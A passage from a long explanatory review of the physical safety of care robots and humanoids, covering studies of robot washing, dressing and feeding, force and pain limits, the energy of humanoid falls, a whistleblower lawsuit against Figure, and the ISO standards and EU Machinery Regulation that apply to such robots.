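The average fell to 60 per cent when participants lowered their arms. The sleeve then hid almost all of the arm from the single camera, and in one trial it caught under the elbow. In another failure, a participant was scratching their head and the robot turned towards the shoulder too early, probably because it could not locate the elbow under the stretched cloth.

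A robot washing someone may have to lean its arm across their stomach or shoulder to reach their far side, and a force sensor in its fingers can't detect that contact. Madan, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *PrioriTouch*, fitted touch sensors along the arm so that the software could work out where the arm was touching the person and how hard.

A robot that senses every contact may still be unable to relieve them all. PrioriTouch uses a robot arm with seven joints. Holding the hand in a fixed position and orientation takes up six of the arm's seven degrees of freedom, which leaves one, roughly a swing of the elbow. If the arm is pressing on both the stomach and the shoulder, that swing may ease one contact and worsen the other. PrioriTouch therefore ranks its goals, such as following the washing path or reducing the force on the stomach. Each goal may use only the movements that do not disturb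 the goals ranked above it.

### Pressing on a soft body

In the collision specification's model, pressing a tool equally far into the hand and the chest produces three times as much force on the hand. A washing robot therefore needs a target force as well as a target depth. Until recently, nobody had recorded in detail how carers wash people.

In *High Fidelity Capture, Reconstruction, and Transfer of Human Demonstrations for Robot-Assisted Bathing* (2026), Lakshmipathy, King and colleagues had three clinicians wash six healthy volunteers, aged 22 to 31, with a wet wipe. The clinicians wore gloves with 65 pressure sensors each, while cameras tracked markers on both the clinician and the volunteer.

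The sensors barely detected gentle washing, and in several recordings the signals were below their detection limit of 0.04 newtons. When the clinicians used both hands, most of the high pressures came from the hand steadying the person, not the one wiping. The researchers suggest that a two-armed washing robot could have a strong arm for support and a quick arm for wiping. This would let it reach the underside of a limb, but the supporting arm would have the same trouble with stopping as a lifting robot.

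The team next transferred a clinician's strokes to a robot arm with a soft hand. They mapped the points of contact from a volunteer's back to a mannequin's and replayed the movement at a twentieth of the original speed. Without touch feedback, the hand pressed too hard and the mannequin shook. When the researchers put one of the gloves on the robot and had it move inward or outward until the total pressure roughly matched the clinician's, the shaking almost stopped.

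Even when the total force matches, the contact can be bad, for example because most of the force passes through one fingertip. Friction sometimes curled the robot's fingers under during a stroke. The curled hand could not reach the target pressure, so the controller kept driving the arm into the mannequin. The researchers added a time limit to stop this. Zhang and colleagues describe a more general safeguard called an energy tank, which limits how much energy the controller may put into a contact so that the force cannot grow uncontrollably.

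Lakshmipathy and colleagues state that their system is "not yet ready for deployment on human subjects". They consider perception the main obstacle, because no existing method tracks the pose and shape of a moving body quickly enough.

With a simulated person, researchers can count such failures without hurting anyone. The benchmark by He and colleagues has a simulated patient whose flesh dents and whose joints move when pushed. The researchers adjusted its forearm and abdomen to respond like those of a medical mannequin. The benchmark uses the improvised limits of 35 newtons for the arm and 21 for the abdomen. Its seven tasks are touching, pushing and scrubbing the forearm, touching and scrubbing the upper arm, and touching and scrubbing the abdomen. Each program attempted every task 20 times.

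The most successful program used a language model to choose among scripted movements, and completed 56 per cent of its attempts safely. VoxPoser, which uses AI models to map where the hand should go and what it should avoid, stayed within the limits whenever it succeeded. Its peak force was typically only 1.5 newtons, but it completed 28 per cent of its attempts. It often failed because it reached the right place and then pushed or scrubbed too weakly. The researchers also tried π0.5, an earlier general-purpose model from Physical Intelligence, without training it for this work. It completed one attempt in 140, and in that one it touched the wrong part of the body.

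A low force is therefore poor evidence of skill, since a robot can keep its force low by doing very little. The safe completion rate also depends heavily on where the researchers set the limit. Lowering it from 0.35 to 0.2 times the pain threshold reduces the scripted program's safe completions to 35 per cent, while raising it to 0.7 times increases them to 71 per cent.

### When the person moves

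The clinicians' volunteers moved a lot, both on their own and in response to being washed, but many dressing methods require the person's arm to stay still. *Bimanual Robot-Assisted Dressing* (2025) presents a method that uses two robot arms to put on tight clothes, a task at which a single arm often fails. The method still assumes that the wearer keeps still, which an elderly person may be unable to do.

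Hao and colleagues allowed the person to move, but their robot took about one second for each step, long enough for a hand moving at 0.3 metres per second to travel 30 centimetres. In *Dressing in Motion*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) shortened the delay by dividing the work between two programs. The slower one plans the next few movements. The faster one finds the bare skin just ahead of the sleeve, compares successive camera readings to estimate how far the arm has moved, and shifts the plan by about the same amount. It does this more than 50 times a second, so the same hand would move less than 6 millimetres between corrections.

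Nine people took part in 252 trials with three garments. In the 36 trials that used the complete method, the robot got the sleeve on 89 per cent of the time and covered 88 per cent of the arm on average. When participants reached out to take an object, it covered only half the arm. The fast corrections helped on average, but not with every garment. They raised coverage from 50 to 83 per cent with a windbreaker, but the robot did slightly better without them on a vest and a shirt.

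In both dressing studies, most of the arm movement began after the hand was in the sleeve. Getting an arm that trembles or jerks away into the opening is probably harder. Hao and colleagues sensibly used large arm movements to stand in for tremors and spasms, but a healthy volunteer who feels the sleeve catch can relax or stop, which a person having a spasm may not be able to do.

Small movements by the person matter even more in feeding. *Demonstration-Based Robotic Feeding Using Dynamic Movement Primitives* (2026) describes a robot that adapts recorded human scooping and feeding motions. It brings the spoon to where its camera first detected the mouth, so if the person turned aside to cough, the spoon would still go to the old position.

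### How much force, and who decides

People differ in where they accept touch. For PrioriTouch, 98 adults with an average age of 58, half of whom reported a disability, marked on a drawing of the body where they would let a robot touch them. They most often chose the arms, hands and back for practical help. Madan and colleagues combined the answers with measured pain thresholds to set a starting limit for each part of the body:

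limit = 0.7 × pain threshold × (times chosen / times the most popular part was chosen)

If people chose the abdomen half as often as the most popular body part, a pain threshold of 60 newtons would give a limit of 21 newtons. The formula is cautious, but it uses people's answers about where touch is welcome to set how hard the robot may touch them. Someone may welcome a robot holding their arm and still bruise easily there.

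The robot therefore adjusts to each person during the wash. If someone says "my stomach hurts a bit", the software lowers the force limit for the abdomen and the arm withdraws. The software then tests new rankings of its goals on a simulated copy of the person, and the robot resumes with the best one. Testing in simulation spares the user these trials, but the pause averages 52 seconds at first and about 30 later. In a separate test, ten of eleven people preferred describing their discomfort in words to specifying a force in newtons.

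Eight people without visible mobility limitations compared this method with a simpler one that always dealt first with whichever contact most exceeded its limit. Seven preferred the learned ranking, but the ratings were close, at 4.82 against 4.65 out of 5 for comfort and 4.65 against 4.59 for safety. Both methods were mediocre at removing the ground coffee that stood in for dirt, with scores of 3.06 and 2.53. The study reasonably supports listening to complaints, but only weakly supports this way of learning from them.

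Other preferences have nothing to do with force. Wu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Embodiment Meets Environment*, distinguish rules that a robot must always follow, such as a minimum distance between a knife and a person, from wishes that it follows when it can, such as not blocking the television during a meal. For a minimum distance, their method limits how fast the robot may approach:

approach speed ≤ α × (distance − minimum distance)

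If α is 1 per second, a robot with 20 centimetres to spare may approach at 20 centimetres per second, and one with 2 centimetres to spare at only 2 centimetres per second. This rule suits the approach, but a washing robot has to switch it off for the part of the body it is about to touch.

Researchers have not agreed on when a robot should stop. In Hao and colleagues' dressing trials, the robot stopped when the force reached 18 newtons or when the participant asked. Sun and colleagues limited tool force to 120 newtons and also ended a trial if the robot stalled for more than five seconds or touched the person in the wrong way. Both force limits apply at the robot's hand, and the force there can be a poor guide to the pressure on the skin. If a snagged cuff concentrated the whole pull on 4 square centimetres of skin, 18 newtons would produce 4.5 newtons per square centimetre and 120 newtons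 would produce 30. The median volunteer in Mainz felt pain on the breastbone at about 18 newtons per square centimetre.

A third system, in *Hybrid Control Strategies for Safe and Adaptive Robot-Assisted Dressing* (2025), pauses when the force reaches 35 newtons, reports a snag through a chatbot and asks the user to free the garment or end the task. In one trial, dressing resumed within about five seconds. This works well for someone with a free hand, but a person who needs help dressing may not be able to free the sleeve.

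### Feeding people outside the laboratory

Feeding robots have had the most contact with disabled users. *Active Robot-Assisted Feeding with a General-Purpose Mobile Manipulator* (2019) describes a robot that used a camera to find the user's mouth and put food inside it. The robot completed roughly 2,000 feedings with nine able-bodied people. Nine people with motor impairments also took part in the evaluation, and one man with such an impairment used the robot at home.

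In *Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System*, Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues tested a later robot outside the laboratory. According to the University of Washington's *assistive feeding robot gets tested outside the lab* (2025), six people with motor impairments used it to eat a meal in a cafeteria, an office or a conference room. One of them, a co-author of the research, then used it at home for five days to eat ten meals.

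ICT&health's *Robotic arm helps paraplegic patient eat independently* reports an accuracy of about 80 per cent in the first study, apparently for picking up food. Failing to pick up food delays a mouthful and is usually harmless. At home, conditions such as eating in bed or in dim light made the task harder. A heavy robot can also tip over the table it stands on.

Two similar projects are just as small. *FEAST* (2025) describes a system that feeds people, gives them drinks and wipes their mouths. *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service* (2026) reports that FEAST's developers interviewed or surveyed 21 disabled people about their needs, then tested the system in homes for five days with two users. *RAF-HI* describes the first use of a feeding robot on a hospital ward, with two patients who had spinal cord injuries.

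The tool can also be designed to tolerate more error. *Kiri-Spoon* (2025) presents a soft spoon that changes shape to hold and release food. Occupational therapists and four residents with limited mobility compared it with the ordinary spoon on Obi, a feeding robot already on sale.

These users could generally direct the robot, refuse a mouthful and judge whether they were ready to swallow. Their experience shows that a feeding robot can give a capable adult more independence. It is much weaker evidence about feeding someone with dementia, who may not understand what the spoon is doing or remember how to stop the robot.

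### From volunteers to daily care

The table lists the main tests. Dashes mark missing figures.

| Study and task | Who took part | Trials | Result | What could stop the robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madan and colleagues, RABBIT, washing a forearm | 11 healthy people, 1 with multiple sclerosis | 120 | Comfort 4.83 out of 5 | — |
| Madan and colleagues, PrioriTouch, wiping an arm and a leg | 8 people without visible mobility limitations | — | 7 of 8 preferred it to a simpler method | A spoken complaint |
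| Lakshmipathy and colleagues, washing a back | Mannequin | — | Total pressure close to a clinician's | Time limit on pushing |
| He and colleagues, seven washing tasks | Simulated person | 140 per program | At best 56% completed within force limits | — |
| Hao and colleagues, dressing one arm | 12 people aged 21–39 | 168 with the new method | 85% of the arm covered | 18 N, lack of progress or the participant |
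| Sun and colleagues, dressing one arm | 9 people | 36 with the full method | Sleeve on in 89% | 120 N, a stall or wrong contact |
| University of Washington, feeding | 6 people with motor impairments | 6 meals, then 10 at home | Users fed themselves | — |

The results are good evidence that robots can wash a forearm or put on a sleeve without discomfort under supervision, and that touch feedback makes them better at it, but they tell us little about rare injuries. Even if none of the 264 dressing trials by Hao and colleagues hurt anyone, the true injury rate could be as high as one in 88, at 95 per cent confidence. At that rate, a resident whom a robot helped with two sleeves every morning and evening would be hurt about every three weeks. The 2,000 feedings lower the upper limit to about one in 670, but at that rate someone who eats 90 mouthfuls a day would still be hurt about once a week.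 Both calculations assume the trials were independent, although they all came from a few people.

More trials with healthy volunteers would not show whether the robots are safe for frail patients. Healthy people feel pain normally, can speak up and can usually pull away, but a frail patient may lack one or more of these protections. A session of about an hour also cannot show what daily rubbing does to thin skin. Tests on mannequins can reveal gross errors, such as the curled fingers, but AIREC's trials showed that a movement that works on mannequins can hurt people.

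Wu and colleagues point out that the people who most need care robots are the least represented in the data used to train the robots. Collecting data from these people is risky, so the safest tasks to start with are probably those like washing a forearm that is resting on a mattress, where the robot can withdraw at any moment without dropping anything. A nurse could watch, hold the stop button and check the skin the next day, which none of these studies reports doing.

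## Humanoids that can fall on people, and the standard being written for them

A nurse can protect a patient by pressing a robot's stop button only if the robot is harmless once it has stopped. Most care robots so far have had wheels or fixed mounts, which keep them upright with the power off. An actively balanced robot, such as a two-legged humanoid, falls when its power or balance control stops, so pressing the button can make it fall on the patient.

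### Why cutting the power makes a humanoid fall

A robot can stand still as long as its centre of mass is above its support polygon, the area of floor enclosed by its points of contact. A four-wheeled base has a wide polygon that hardly changes, but a biped's polygon is the area under and between its feet, which shrinks to the outline of one foot during every step. In *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards*, the report of a study group at the engineering association IEEE, Prather and Keller (2025) trace both a humanoid's agility and its main hazards to this changing base.

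According to Brooks, current humanoids sense the forces under their feet and use powerful motors to correct any imbalance. Without those corrections a small lean grows by itself, because gravity tips the robot harder the further it leans. For small angles, the lean after t seconds is:

θ(t) = θ₀ × cosh(t / τ), where τ = √(h / g)

Here θ₀ is the initial lean, h the height of the centre of mass and g the acceleration due to gravity. The function cosh starts at 1 and soon grows exponentially. If the centre of mass is 0.9 metres up, τ is 0.3 seconds. A robot that locks its joints while leaning by 1 degree will lean by 2 degrees after 0.4 seconds and hit the floor after about 1.6 seconds. From 5 degrees, it will hit the floor after about 1.1 seconds. If the joints go limp, the knees fold and the robot falls faster.

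Prather and Keller write that engineers must assume a humanoid's locked pose is unstable. Agility therefore gave Digit a different emergency stop, called Stop Category 1. The motors keep their power until the robot has come to rest without falling over, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* reports that Digit also has a safety controller for functions that meet performance level d.

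This design is sensible for most emergencies, such as a person in the way, but it does not help if the battery fails, a knee motor burns out or the balancing software is at fault.

### The energy of a fall

An 80-kilogram humanoid with its centre of mass 0.9 metres above the floor releases this much energy when it falls flat:

E = m × g × h = 80 × 9.81 × 0.9 ≈ 700 joules

In the contact model behind the pain limits, a brief chest impact at the permitted 280 newtons stores about 1.6 joules (F²/2k) in the tissue. The fall releases roughly 450 times as much energy.

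The ratio exaggerates the likely harm, because the floor and the robot's own structure would usually absorb most of the energy. But even if only 1 per cent of the energy went into someone's chest, the same model gives a peak force of √(2 × 25,000 × 7), or about 590 newtons, more than twice the limit.

The speed of a fall is also far outside the usual range. If a 1.8-metre robot topples like a stiff pole, its head hits the floor at about 7 metres per second. The 10-kilogram arm in the earlier chest example could move at only 0.63 metres per second.

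The robot is still dangerous after the impact because it weighs 785 newtons, and the limit for a sustained push on the chest is 140 newtons. Prather and Keller warn that a collapsing humanoid could trap whatever is underneath, including a toddler or an elderly person. They put the average current humanoid at 163 centimetres tall and 66 kilograms, somewhat smaller than the one in this example. Every maker except 1X and Clone covers its robots in metal, carbon fibre or hard plastic.

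### Brooks's advice to stay 3 metres away

Brooks advises people to stay at least 3 metres from a full-size humanoid that is walking, partly because of its height and partly because of how it keeps its balance. When the robot starts to tip, its motors drive the legs hard to recover. The legs push that energy into the ground within a few hundred milliseconds if the recovery succeeds, but are still moving fast as the robot goes down if it fails. A 12-kilogram leg moving at 3 metres per second carries 54 joules, in addition to the energy of the fall.

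A reader suggested that the robot could cut its motors as soon as it detected a fall. Brooks replied that the limbs would keep the energy they already had and would land like an axe.

Brooks gives no calculation for the 3 metres, but the figure is plausible. A rigid robot 1.8 metres tall, with an arm stretched out ahead of it, might reach 2.4 metres from its feet if it fell. The other 60 centimetres allow for about one stumbling step. A Digit once fell when Brooks was much too close to it, and he has not gone near a walking one since, though Digit has changed a good deal in that time. A circle with a radius of 3 metres covers 28 square metres, more than most bedrooms, so a robot under this rule could not help anyone out of bed.

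Brooks's argument about size needs a correction. Small humanoids seem fairly safe, and he warns against assuming the same of large ones. If a robot doubles in every dimension, its mass grows eightfold, and he concludes that the motors must put in eight times as much energy. That would be right if the limbs moved the same distance as before, but they are also twice as long. The same applies to a fall, because the centre of mass starts twice as high:

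fall energy ∝ mass × height ∝ s³ × s = s⁴

Here s is the scale factor, so doubling the size multiplies the fall energy by 16. A robot 50 per cent larger has about five times the energy, rather than Brooks's 3.4 times. The table applies this scaling to copies of the 80-kilogram robot.

| Size | Mass (kg) | Height of centre of mass (m) | Fall energy (J) | Time to fall from a 1-degree lean, joints locked (s) |
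|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 10 | 0.45 | 44 | 1.1 |
| Three-quarters | 34 | 0.68 | 220 | 1.4 |
| Full | 80 | 0.90 | 700 | 1.6 |

Brooks's conclusion is therefore stronger than it looks from his own numbers. The larger robot takes longer to fall, though, which gives a healthy adult slightly more time to step away. Even the half-size robot releases nearly 30 times the energy of a permitted chest impact, so small humanoids are safer but not necessarily safe. Real robots are also not exact scaled copies of each other, and a designer can give a tall one unusually light limbs.

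### What makers have done about falls

Prather and Keller suggest classifying robots by how they respond to an emergency stop, a fault or a loss of power. The last column below lists what each response needs in order to work.

| Level | Response | What has to work |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cut all power immediately | Nothing |
| 1 | Apply brakes | The brakes |
| 2 | Curl up to take less space, regardless of surroundings | Motors, power and joint control |
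| 3 | Check the surroundings and move to a safe state | Cameras and planning software as well; a higher grade adds reserve power for the joints |
| 4 | Always move so that a failure would endanger nobody, for example by keeping poses that would collapse away from people | Nothing at the moment of failure, but good detection and planning beforehand |

Curling up and moving to a safe state both rely on parts that may have just failed. A robot that always keeps a harmless pose avoids this problem, but it has to track everyone nearby all the time, and some jobs may not allow such a pose.

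The German company Neura makes an 80-kilogram, two-legged robot called 4NE1. Neura's founder, David Reger, told the Wall Street Journal, in a report that Mint republished, that the robot first tries to recover its balance if, say, a knee stops responding. If it cannot, he said, it collapses onto itself like an imploding building.

A controlled collapse could help people standing nearby. If the robot lands within half a metre of its feet instead of toppling to its full length of about 1.8 metres, the area where it could hit someone shrinks by a factor of 13. The fall still releases energy, although motors that resist as the joints fold could absorb much of it. A controlled collapse gives little protection to someone the robot is holding, and a failed knee may make the robot fall sideways anyway. Reger's account describes what the robot should do but includes no test results.

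Agility tries to act before anything fails. Tangermann (2026), in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*, reports that the company's Digit 5, unveiled in September, continuously looks out for people and moves aside, stops or sits down when it detects someone. In a promotional video, it drops to its knees as a person comes round a corner. Agility's technology chief, Pras Velagapudi, said that the robot's response depends on what sort of human presence it detects.

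Kneeling is probably the best of these measures for a legged robot. It lowers the centre of mass and puts the shins on the floor, giving the robot a much larger support polygon. Someone can then cut the power without making it topple, so the robot has an ordinary safe state again. Standing still protects people less, because the robot has to keep balancing.

The measure works only if the robot detects the person in time to kneel. In the earlier example, a robot that needed 2 seconds to reach a safe stop had to begin when the person was almost 5 metres away, and a person who comes round a corner may be much closer. Digit 5 can repeatedly lift 50 pounds (23 kilograms), and that load held 1.2 metres up adds about 270 joules to a fall. A promotional video shows that the robot can kneel for a person, but not how often it fails to.

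Other companies avoid legs. Dexmate puts long arms on a wheeled base that holds the battery and electronics. The robot stays upright when the power fails, which removes the hazard that matters most here. Like any wheeled robot, it can still tip if it drives off a step or reaches too far with a heavy load, so co-founder Yuzhe Qin overstated its stability when he told the Journal, "It will not fall." Brooks expects humanoids to get wheels for feet, a prediction that also suits his own business.

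Designers can also make a robot lighter or weaker. Brad Porter's company, Cobot, makes wheeled robots that push carts in hospitals, and he stresses that they move at walking speed and do not have a crushing grip. Low speed and a weak grip limit the harm an arm can do, but a light humanoid can still fall. A 30-kilogram robot with its centre of mass at the same height as the full-size robot's would release about 265 joules. Even with padding that compressed by 5 centimetres, a tenth of the full-size robot's energy would reach a person with an average force of 1,400 newtons.

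Noble Machines, a Californian company, makes a different argument for its two-legged robot, which is meant for construction sites and mines. Its chief executive, Wei Ding, points out that the robot can replace a person who would otherwise work near toxic chemicals or heavy machinery. A humanoid that sometimes falls could still reduce injuries overall in such places, especially if nobody else has to be nearby. The argument does not apply to a care home, where someone is always nearby.

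### The lawsuit against Figure

A powerful humanoid can also injure someone while it is standing. Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025) reports that Robert Gruendel, Figure's former head of product safety, sued the company in federal court in Northern California on 21 November 2025. He alleges that Figure fired him for raising safety concerns.

Landymore's *Whistleblower Says He Was Fired for Warning Execs* summarises Gruendel's main claims. Gruendel says that in his impact tests, the Figure 02 robot moved at "super-human speed" and produced impacts "twenty times higher than the threshold of pain." He estimated the force at more than twice what it takes to fracture an adult's skull. He also says that a malfunctioning robot punched a refrigerator, narrowly missing an employee and leaving a quarter-inch-deep gash in the steel door.

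Mike Kalil's *‘Skull-Cracking Force’* gives further details from the complaint. Gruendel alleges that a robot came within two feet of kicking someone in the head, that employees stood near robots without the required barriers or reliable emergency stops, and that Figure dropped work on certifying its emergency stop. He also alleges that the company removed a physical safety feature because an engineer disliked how it looked, and that it showed investors a detailed safety plan, then cut it back after they had committed their money.

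Gruendel and Figure give different reasons for his dismissal. Gruendel says the company told him on 2 September 2025 that its business direction had changed, a few weeks after giving him a raise and a favourable review. Figure told CNBC that it had dismissed him for poor performance and would discredit his "falsehoods" in court. Ngo (2025) reports in *Engineer says he was fired* that Gruendel wants damages and a jury trial. No court seems to have ruled on his claims.

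The force claim is hard to judge without the test data. The pain limits that Behrens and colleagues proposed for blunt impacts include 90 newtons for the temple and 390 for the fingertip, so twenty times the threshold could mean 1,800 newtons or 7,800. The size of the contact surface also matters.

An ordinary industrial arm can also break a skull, so high force alone would not prove that Figure was careless. The robot's safety depends on whether anything reliably keeps it slow near people or away from them. The claims about barriers and emergency stops would therefore be more serious than the force measurement if the court found them true. Those claims concern Figure 02, an older model, and Figure has since released a softer successor.

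### What ISO 25785-1 covers

ISO is writing a safety standard, ISO 25785-1, for robots that must balance actively. According to ISO's project proposal, existing standards do not fully cover these robots. ISO 3691-4, for driverless industrial trucks, excludes them. ISO 10218, for industrial robots, does not address the risks of moving around, and ISO 13482, for care robots, does not apply in factories.

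Prather and Keller find that existing robot standards generally assume a base that is fixed or stable without power. One American standard for mobile robots, R15.08-1, does not exclude legged robots and requires the robot to remain stable as it travels, but its methods for checking this consider only a load that is too heavy or too far from the base. ISO 13482 refers designers to stability tests for wheelchairs, which do not cover walking.

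Agility proposed the new standard, according to Automation World. The committee avoided the word "humanoid" because its members could not easily agree on what counts as one. ISO defines a robot as having "actively controlled stability" if it needs active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. The definition also includes four-legged robots and robots that balance on wheels. This is a good choice because the hazard depends much more on how a robot stays upright than on whether it looks human.

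The standard will also apply only in industrial environments, meaning workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. ISO leaves homes to other standards, such as ISO 13482. It also excludes medical and rehabilitation robots, and robots whose speed and direction are entirely under an operator's control, even though these could fall with just as much force. Part 1 covers the robot itself. A later Part 2 will cover its installation for a particular job, which raises many of the practical questions, such as who may walk past and what the floor is like.

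ZDNet Korea reported in February 2026 on a talk by Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at A3, an American automation trade association. In May 2025, ISO approved work on the standard, and more than 120 experts from 17 countries are taking part. They met in Boston in July 2025, in Barcelona that October and then in Seoul. Franklin expects publication around May 2028 and called the 36-month schedule fast for a standard.

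By late 2026 the text had reached the committee-draft stage, in which committee members review and comment on it. Under the steps listed in Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, it still needs their agreement, a wider round of comments and voting across ISO, and final approval, so the requirements could change considerably.

Some makers hope to let their robots out of fenced areas before the standard is due. In the comments on Brooks's essay, a reader who appeared to speak for Agility called 24 months a conservative estimate for doing this in a factory, which would mean autumn 2027, several months ahead of the standard. Brooks was sceptical, and he expects nobody to certify walking humanoids for areas shared with people until someone invents a much safer design. Prather and Keller note that without a dedicated standard, each manufacturer must prove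 on its own that its robot is safe enough.

### What nobody can measure yet

Novanta, which helps write the standard, says the working group wants to define safe outcomes and let manufacturers decide how to achieve them. This makes sense while designs are changing so quickly. But a required outcome is useful only if someone can test for it, and Prather and Keller found no standard method for testing whether a robot's balance functions work. Standards also lack a shared definition of stability. An engineer may mean that a system settles into equilibrium, while someone else may mean that the robot does not fall over or does not hurt anyone.

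Performance levels, which are based on dangerous failures per hour, are a poor fit for falls. A humanoid's chance of falling depends on what it is doing and what it is standing on:

falls per hour = steps per hour × chance of a fall per step

A hypothetical robot takes 2,000 steps an hour and falls once in 10 million steps on a dry floor but once in 10,000 on a wet one. It would fall about once every 5,000 hours in a dry warehouse and once every 5 hours on a wet floor. If 1 per cent of its steps were on wet patches, it would average one fall in about 450 hours, which is far from the rate on either surface. More than 90 per cent of the falls would happen on the wet patches, and all of them could happen without a broken part.

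Carmakers face the same difficulty with automated driving. Prather and Keller explain that carmakers use ISO 21448 to analyse hazards that arise when everything works as designed, and ISO 26262 to analyse hazards from faults. The study group recommends a similar approach for humanoids. It also accepts that designers cannot eliminate falls, but can only reduce the risk and assess what remains.

The group's proposed tests would measure how a robot balances when pushed, walks over obstacles, carries loads, handles objects, recovers from a fall and makes physical contact with a person. The first of these is easy to illustrate. If the front edge of the feet is 10 centimetres ahead of the robot's centre of mass, a steady push from behind at a height of 1.2 metres starts to tip the 80-kilogram robot at:

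F = 80 × 9.81 × 0.1 / 1.2 ≈ 65 newtons

Above that force, the robot has to lean into the push or take a step. A frail woman who grabbed the robot to steady herself could easily pull harder, and she would be standing where it needed to step. A laboratory can measure the largest push a robot withstands, but the result may change with the floor, the load, the direction of the push and the next software update. Prather and Keller warn that testing every combination would be at the limit of what is practical.

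Research has not yet filled the gap. EUROBench, a five-year European project, developed tests for many robot abilities, including balance, but none of the earlier research the group reviewed had become part of a standard. A subcommittee of the standards body ASTM is working on tests for legged robots.

A laboratory could already measure some useful quantities by making a robot fall many times next to an instrumented dummy and recording how far from its feet the robot lands, how hard it hits and how long it takes to kneel. The standard could reasonably require makers to publish these results, even though nobody can yet give a trustworthy fall rate for every workplace.

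Prather and Keller also want companies to keep gaining experience with humanoids around people instead of waiting for the standards to be finished. That is reasonable where trained workers can keep their distance. Companies can gather much of the evidence on how often humanoids fall by running them behind barriers, at little risk to anyone, but they can't learn that way how people behave when a falling humanoid is within reach.

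## What safety standards ask of robots that touch people

A robot that touches people may face quite different rules in a factory, a home and a hospital. Suppose, for example, that a company wants to sell a wheeled home robot that helps people stand up from a chair. The robot puts its two padded arms around an elderly woman's ribs, takes part of her weight while she straightens her legs, and lets go once she is steady.

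### Factories: ISO 10218

The revised ISO 10218 came out in early 2025 after nearly eight years of work, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025). Part 1 covers the robot and Part 2 its installation for a particular job. The revision added the requirements for collaborative work from ISO/TS 15066, new robot classes with their own test methods, and cybersecurity requirements.

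It also dropped the idea that a robot can be collaborative in itself. This is sensible because the same arm may be harmless with a foam pad on its wrist and dangerous with a knife. Zanella and colleagues explain that engineers can now design, verify and validate only an application as collaborative. They also warn that people who believe a "cobot" is inherently safe may neglect other protection.

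For an application without a fence, the standard requires a risk assessment and usually either a protective distance or limits on force and pressure. Engineers can check the distance or the limits by measuring the finished installation. They don't have to show that the robot performs its task well, so a robot that drops every part can comply if the falling parts don't endanger anyone.

The chair robot falls outside ISO 10218 because it works in a home. Assessing the whole application would still suit it well, because the risk depends on the woman's weight, the height of her chair and whether her rug slips. But while a company installing a robot in a factory can measure the actual workplace, the maker of a home robot has to vouch in advance for its safety in thousands of rooms that the maker will never see.

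### Homes and care: ISO 13482

The chair robot would probably count as a "physical assistant robot" under the 2014 edition of ISO 13482, meaning one that supplements or augments a person's own abilities. *Robots at your service*, a consumer guide from the British standards body BSI, lists helping people get up from a chair, get out of the bath and dress among the tasks of personal care robots.

The 2014 edition relies mainly on risk assessment. ISO requires makers to consider wrong decisions by the robot, sudden movements by people, differences in users' physical condition and, for robots like this one, variation in human anatomy. After adding protective measures, the maker must prove that the remaining risk is acceptable, and what counts as acceptable depends on the application.

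The standard lets robots touch people, and it defines "allowed contact" as any touching that the manufacturer permits. It provides for limits on speed and force, but the manufacturer has to work out suitable numbers. ISO wrote in 2014 that no exhaustive, internationally recognised data on pain or injury limits existed for impacts. A manufacturer that uses numbers from elsewhere must show that they are appropriate, which would be hard if the numbers came from healthy adults and the robot were to touch an 85-year-old. ISO suggested that future editions might add data for children, elderly people and pregnant women.

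The maker does the verification. BSI notes that a court could use the standard as a benchmark of good practice after a serious incident, even if the maker never claimed to follow it.

The 2014 edition was still current in June 2026, nearly a year after ISO had registered the final draft of its replacement. The draft that went to a vote in 2024 removed the clauses on robots that carry people and stated that the document provides no requirements for transporting people, although the final text may differ. Carrying the woman to a wheelchair probably counts as transport, though helping her to her feet probably does not. Robohub's *ISO to adopt nursing-care robot safety standards* (2013) had listed help with lifting and moving patients among the main functions that ISO's first care-robot standards would cover.

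The draft has a new chapter on wearable robots, which covers the forces they apply to the body and the joint injuries they cause when they push a limb beyond its range of motion. The chair robot could cause the same injuries by forcing a stiff shoulder upwards, but the woman doesn't wear it. The general clause on physical contact between people and robots is only about a page long.

Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher at a South Korean research institute, thinks the revision avoids the hardest problem, which is that a person and a robot keep changing each other's behaviour. For example, the woman might lean back because the arms startle her, and the robot might respond by pulling harder. In IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026), Lee argues that the standard has no binding criteria or test methods for the resulting hazards.

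Lee's criticism is fair for handling but would be too harsh if applied to the whole draft. The 2024 text has a binding annex on the performance of safety functions and requires makers to verify their protection against many hazards. It also has an annex with example safety tests for robots that ride in elevators. Its list of contents shows no comparable test for lifting a person.

Other documents are unlikely to fill this gap soon. ISO publishes guidance on applying the 2014 edition to close contact, but the guidance is not binding. VDE's *Robots for household and similar use* (2026) announces a draft international standard for household robots, IEC 63682, which was open for comment until July 2026. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* is a working draft of requirements common to industrial and service robots. A third draft, ISO's *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots*, excludes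 hazards that arise while a robot is transporting people.

### The EU Machinery Regulation

The Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, applies from 20 January 2027 without a transition period. It requires a risk assessment but gives no figures for distance or force. The 2024 draft of ISO 13482 has an annex relating its clauses to the Regulation, so the committee evidently hopes ISO 13482 will become a harmonised standard.

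The Regulation adds rules for safety functions that rely on machine learning. According to Gowling WLG's *UK Machinery Legislation* (2026), an independent assessor called a notified body must examine any safety component with "self-evolving behaviour" that performs a safety function, and any machine with such a system built in. The maker cannot declare compliance on its own. The maker must also design the machine to stay within defined limits however its behaviour changes.

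If the chair robot used a self-learning network to detect people and trigger its protective stop, that network would need outside assessment. The network that plans the lift might not, if the maker relied on a conventional force limiter for safety. Limiting force works well for collisions, where low force is safe. During a lift, low force may let the woman fall, so the network that keeps hold of her arguably performs a safety function too.

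It is also debatable whether a network has "self-evolving behaviour" if its maker stops training it before sale. Gowling WLG reads the rule as covering any machinery that uses machine learning for safety functions. A narrower reading would exempt many of today's networks from mandatory outside assessment, although their behaviour can be just as hard to predict as that of networks that keep learning after sale.

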